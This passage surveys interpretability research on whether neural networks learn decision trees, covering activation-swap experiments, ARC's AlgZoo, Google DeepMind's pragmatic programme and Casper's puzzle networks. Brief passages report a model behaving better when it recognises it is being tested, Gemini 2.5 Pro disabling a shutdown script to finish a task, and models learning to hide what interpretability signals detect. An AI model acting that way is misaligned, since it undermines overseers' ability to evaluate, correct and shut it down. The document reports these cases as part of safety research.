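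Testing for this requires a rule with several steps, such as a benefit eligibility policy. Suppose applicants aged 65 or over qualify if they have lived in the country for ten years, and younger applicants qualify if their income is below 30,000. This rule has the same form as "if x1 then x2, else x3". A model cannot apply it correctly by adding up separate scores for age, residence and income, as four example applicants show.

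| Applicant | 65 or over | Ten years' residence | Income below 30,000 | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | no | no | yes | yes |
| Q | yes | yes | no | yes |
| R | no | yes | no | no |
| S | yes | no | yes | no |

Together, P and Q have each property once, and so do R and S. If each property contributes a fixed vote, the two pairs have the same combined score, so no cutoff can accept both P and Q while rejecting both R and S. A model that gets all four right must combine the properties in some way, but it could do so with two detectors for the "yes" cases, as network A does, instead of a tree.

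An experimenter could put the policy in the prompt of a production-scale model and confirm that the model applies it correctly to many applicants. The experimenter could then find where the model stores the result of the age test and replace P's result with Q's. As with the same swap on network A, P and Q both get a "yes" before the swap, but under the policy the answer after it should be "no", because P has not lived in the country for ten years. To test for silence, the experimenter could check if, after the swap, the model still evaluates whether P's income is low enough. This test should be repeated with the facts in a different order, since a model that reads the income first may evaluate it before reading the age.

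The experiment should start with prompts that make the model answer immediately. If the model can write out its reasoning first, it carries out part of the procedure in the text, and the experimenter would have to edit the written conclusions as well as the activations. Longer policies could then be used to test whether the model keeps a separate result for each step or starts to rely on shortcuts, as the path-finding transformer did when the path was too long for its layers to follow.

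## Which problems researchers propose to solve first

Researchers disagree about whether to start with a production-scale language model, as in the eligibility experiment, or a much smaller one. Some want to understand small networks completely before moving on to larger ones, while others want to solve practical problems in current models and accept partial understanding. The choice matters for the study of decision trees because a complete account of a network would have to include its splits, while a practical method may work without them.

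### Problems that both sides share

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. Sharkey's coauthors include people who later took different sides, such as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

Each step removes a different obstacle to finding a decision procedure. A good decomposition would turn a split spread over many neurons into a single object that researchers can swap or remove. A description turns that object into a claim, such as "this direction holds the result of the age test". Validation can then rule out other descriptions that predict the same answers. The paper also covers model organisms, which are networks that researchers train to have a known property. If a search failed on a model organism with a planted decision tree, researchers could tell which of the three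 steps had gone wrong.

### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a personal essay by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, gives two reasons for trying to understand networks completely. The first is that a model's behaviour often fits several explanations, especially if the model may be hiding its aims. The essay compares behavioural tests to debugging by printing one value at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger. The second reason is that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on future systems.

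The essay proposes two kinds of measurement. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers predict the feature's activations from the explanation, put the predicted values into the network and see whether its performance drops. To test a circuit, they use causal scrubbing. The strictest versions of these tests currently give every method a score of zero, so researchers use weaker ones. The essay recommends that the field reward stricter testing even when the results look less impressive.

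The essay cites as evidence of progress a 2022 circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, which contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and left the MLPs unexplained. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity. The comparison favours the sparse models because the researchers trained them to be readable, a difference the essay acknowledges. It says that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. The next goal could be a fully readable model at the level of GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model. Such a model might reveal patterns that help with GPT-2.

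One reader replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides the answer. Finding a decision tree's age split, for example, doesn't prove that age decides the case, because another part of the network may contain an exception.

Another reader asked whether researchers might find a valid explanation for each of many small sets of inputs but none for all inputs together. Attribution graphs for separate prompts leave this kind of gap, because they can cover every leaf of a decision tree without showing its splits.

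### Very small networks as test cases

*AlgZoo* (January 2026) shows how far researchers are from fully understanding neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

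| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built network | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% | full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons | partial |

With two numbers, a and b, the task is a single oblique split that tests whether b is larger than a. In ARC's hand-built version, the hidden neurons end up holding ReLU(b - a) and ReLU(a - b). The trained version is less tidy, so ARC explained it by dividing the possible inputs into six regions and checking the weights in each. Within a region, the output is a weighted sum of a and b. This method is close to the exact conversion of a ReLU network into a decision tree.

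ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from its weights instead of measured on test examples. It scores these estimates in two ways. The first compares their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For the 432-parameter network, an estimate from 1,000 random sequences would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, so a deduction using the same amount of computation would have to be at least as accurate. For the smallest network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that sampling would have needed tens of thousands of samples to match.

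The second score, surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, how unlikely each fact behind an explanation is. A yes/no fact that could equally well have gone the other way adds one bit. The total also includes any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. For the smallest network, the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, comparisons in four of the regions add 4, and two near-equalities in the other regions add about 22, for a total of about 40. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it. It considers it plausible that this network meets that condition.

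Surprise accounting penalizes explanations that list every region. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for a much deeper network the list would take far more bits than the weights contain. By this standard, an exact but enormous tree does not count as an explanation. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. One neuron's value is approximately the largest number so far (or zero if all are negative) minus the newest number. It is zero when the newest number is positive and the largest so far, so it records both a yes/no result and a magnitude. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons become more complex. The hand-built network extends the same idea to all ten positions,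 but ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to it.

ARC challenges other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling. They can average the error over copies of the network with noise added to the weights, so that a lucky guess for one network doesn't count as success.

Meeting the challenge would not necessarily reveal a decision procedure. Networks A and B, for example, have the same accuracy, so estimating accuracy would not distinguish them. ARC itself suggests that "interpretability" may not be the right name for its approach. But ARC also hopes to estimate the probability of rare events, which is useful for finding hidden branches. If one input in a million takes a branch, it takes about a million random samples to encounter it once, while a deduction from the weights might find it sooner.

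### The case for practical tasks first

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announces that the company's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse engineer models completely. The team instead chooses a safety goal and a "proxy task", an objective test on a current model that tracks progress toward the goal. It tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

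Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had a limited understanding of the mechanism.

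The intervention changed the result of something like a split on "is this a test?" but did not identify the rule behind it. Google DeepMind notes that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. It considers this unlikely in this case.

Researchers investigated another example without needing access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was unsure which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

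The team gives several reasons for doubting that complete reverse engineering is within reach:

- Models spread features across layers as well as neurons.
- Models can compensate for a removed part, which makes ablations hard to interpret.
- Models increasingly work in many steps and use outside tools, which makes their procedures more complex.
- Training readable models shows no sign of becoming cheap enough for the largest systems.

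It also draws on its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these tools reproduced the activations, but later concluded that it had learned little from this measure of accuracy. It learned more by testing predictions. For example, it expected classifiers built on a few of these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

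The team thinks networks contain some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. If so, a tree extracted from a language model might have the right main branches and predict most answers, but miss the exceptions that an auditor is often looking for.

Nanda (2025) presented the team's case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Wiblin reports from an interview that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". The team takes a milder position, calling complete reverse engineering one bet among several, and doesn't want the work to stop. But it holds studies of toy models to a higher standard, because these models' quirks may not carry over to larger systems.

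To address the cost, the ambitious essay suggests applying sparse training to a small part of an existing model. One reader added that using interpretability signals to correct models encourages them to hide what the signals detect, but thought that deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

A critic of the pragmatic programme objected that the most important discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's, had no foreseeable application. The Google DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who measure success by practical results end up neglecting understanding. But proxy tasks can also test understanding. Google DeepMind accepts a prediction about the effect of an intervention as evidence, so a swap that turns an eligible applicant into an ineligible one, as the policy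 predicts, would satisfy both sides.

### Two networks with secret rules

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper describes two puzzles he set because he thought researchers usually picked tasks that suited their methods. Each puzzle was a network trained on labels generated by a secret rule. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn spent about 24 working hours on each puzzle before writing up their results.

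The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. The secret rule measured how much an image differed, pixel by pixel, from one image of a 1. Images that differed very little or very much were in class 1, and the rest were in class 0. This amounts to a small decision tree with two thresholds on the total difference. If every pixel of the reference image is either black or white, the total difference is a weighted sum of the input pixels plus a constant, so both tests are oblique splits.

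In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that, of the 200 neurons in the last hidden layer, 48 respond to images like the reference, 31 respond to images like its negative, and 121 do nothing useful. If either of the first two groups responds strongly enough, the network outputs 1. Like network A, it has detectors for the two "yes" leaves and defaults to "no".

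Fixing one group at its lowest activation reduced accuracy to chance on the images that group should detect and barely affected accuracy on the others, so the network nearly passes the removal test. Setting the neurons to zero instead would have been misleading, because the detectors for the negative image rest below zero. The rule that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn inferred agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, and Casper confirmed it. However, he had published the reference image as a hint, and another participant used that image to find the rule without looking inside the network.

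The second network, a one-layer transformer, received two whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112. A short program produced the labels by keeping a running total:

1. Start at 0, and add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. Add 5.5 if x + y is less than 133 and the total is below -3.
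5. Answer 0 if the total is negative, and 1 otherwise.

After training on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network was right on 98.6% of all pairs. But in their second write-up, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found two scores in the weights instead of this program. Each score is the sum of one stored value for x and one for y, and the MLP answers 1 if both scores are above their thresholds. When they replaced internal values with others that should be interchangeable if this account is correct, the network was still right on about 94% of pairs.

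They concluded that the network had mostly memorized its training examples in compressed form and interpolated between them to label new pairs, so recovering the original program from the weights would be intractable. They did not see this as a loss, because they were interested in what the network does and had worked out most of that, and they did not expect the original program to help them predict its behaviour better. Casper agreed that it was no loss for the field in general and accepted the solution "with an asterisk", but he took the result as evidence against assuming that networks generally learn programs.

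In Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's account, the network still uses discrete logic. An AND of two threshold tests is a tree with two splits, although each split here compares a sum of memorized values with a threshold. As in modular addition, the network received each number as a separate symbol, so it had no magnitude to square or take a root of. A search for the program's five steps would have failed, and researchers might have concluded that the network contained no discrete logic. High accuracy on labels made by a rule therefore doesn't show whether the network uses that rule, a different one, or none.

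The network learned the repeating part of the rule well, but it made mistakes near the curved boundaries between the two classes. The repeating part depends only on x, so storing one value for each x would be enough to represent it. That doesn't explain why the curves were harder, which remains an open question.

Two puzzles aren't enough to establish how often networks learn something other than the rule that produced their labels. The tests were easy for the network to compute in the image puzzle but not in the number puzzle. An experimenter could check whether this difference matters by training the same transformer on a rule made of two thresholds on sums of stored values. Varying the share of pairs used in training would also show whether missing examples lead the network to interpolate.

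Newer puzzles differ in what they reward. In *Capture the Flag Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Acelas set three challenges in which a program scores submitted rules or weights on a held-out test set. This measures fidelity, so a solver could do well without explaining the network. In Bau Lab's monthly series, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, solvers must describe the algorithm. In one puzzle from 2026, a transformer reads several numbers from 0 to 99, with the tens and ones digits as separate tokens, and finds the largest. It could compare the tens first and use the ones only to break ties, as a decision tree would, or combine the digits into a single value before comparing. Bau Lab trained the network to 100% accuracy, so its answers can't show which procedure it uses.

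### What each proposal would have researchers build

The table applies the proposals to learned decision procedures. The last column is an inference from each proposal's methods.

| Proposal | What to build | Measure of success | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | better ways to divide networks, describe the parts and check the descriptions | descriptions that pass validation | which step needs work, if the correct answer is known |
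| *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* | a fully readable model at the level of GPT-1 | performance that survives strict replacement tests | even small language models depend on detail that current methods miss |
| ARC | a method that deduces accuracy from the weights | an error no larger than that of sampling with the same computation | the method misses structure that affects the answers |
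| Google DeepMind | the simplest method that solves a chosen task on a current model | results on the task, compared with simpler methods | the method doesn't help with this task, whatever logic the model contains |
| Casper | networks whose labelling rule the solvers don't know | recovery of the rule, or a tested explanation of the network | the tools are too weak, or the network learned something else |

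The proposals differ most in how they would treat a partly correct tree. Suppose researchers found a tree that predicts 95% of a model's eligibility decisions. Under the pragmatic approach, the tree could be enough if the task were to predict most decisions or to change how the model treats age. Under the ambitious approach, the remaining 5% would need an explanation, because those decisions could depend on a branch the tree is missing.

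Researchers could test how much this difference matters by adapting an exercise that Google DeepMind cites, in which one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to find it. Here, two teams would look for a rare exception to the eligibility policy, with the same time and computing budget. The first would use prompts, probes and steering, and the second would try to reconstruct the decision procedure. If the first team found the exception as reliably as the second, this kind of audit would not need complete reconstruction. If only the second team found it, the unexplained 5% would deserve more attention. If neither did, both approaches would need better tools before auditors could rely on them to find rare branches.
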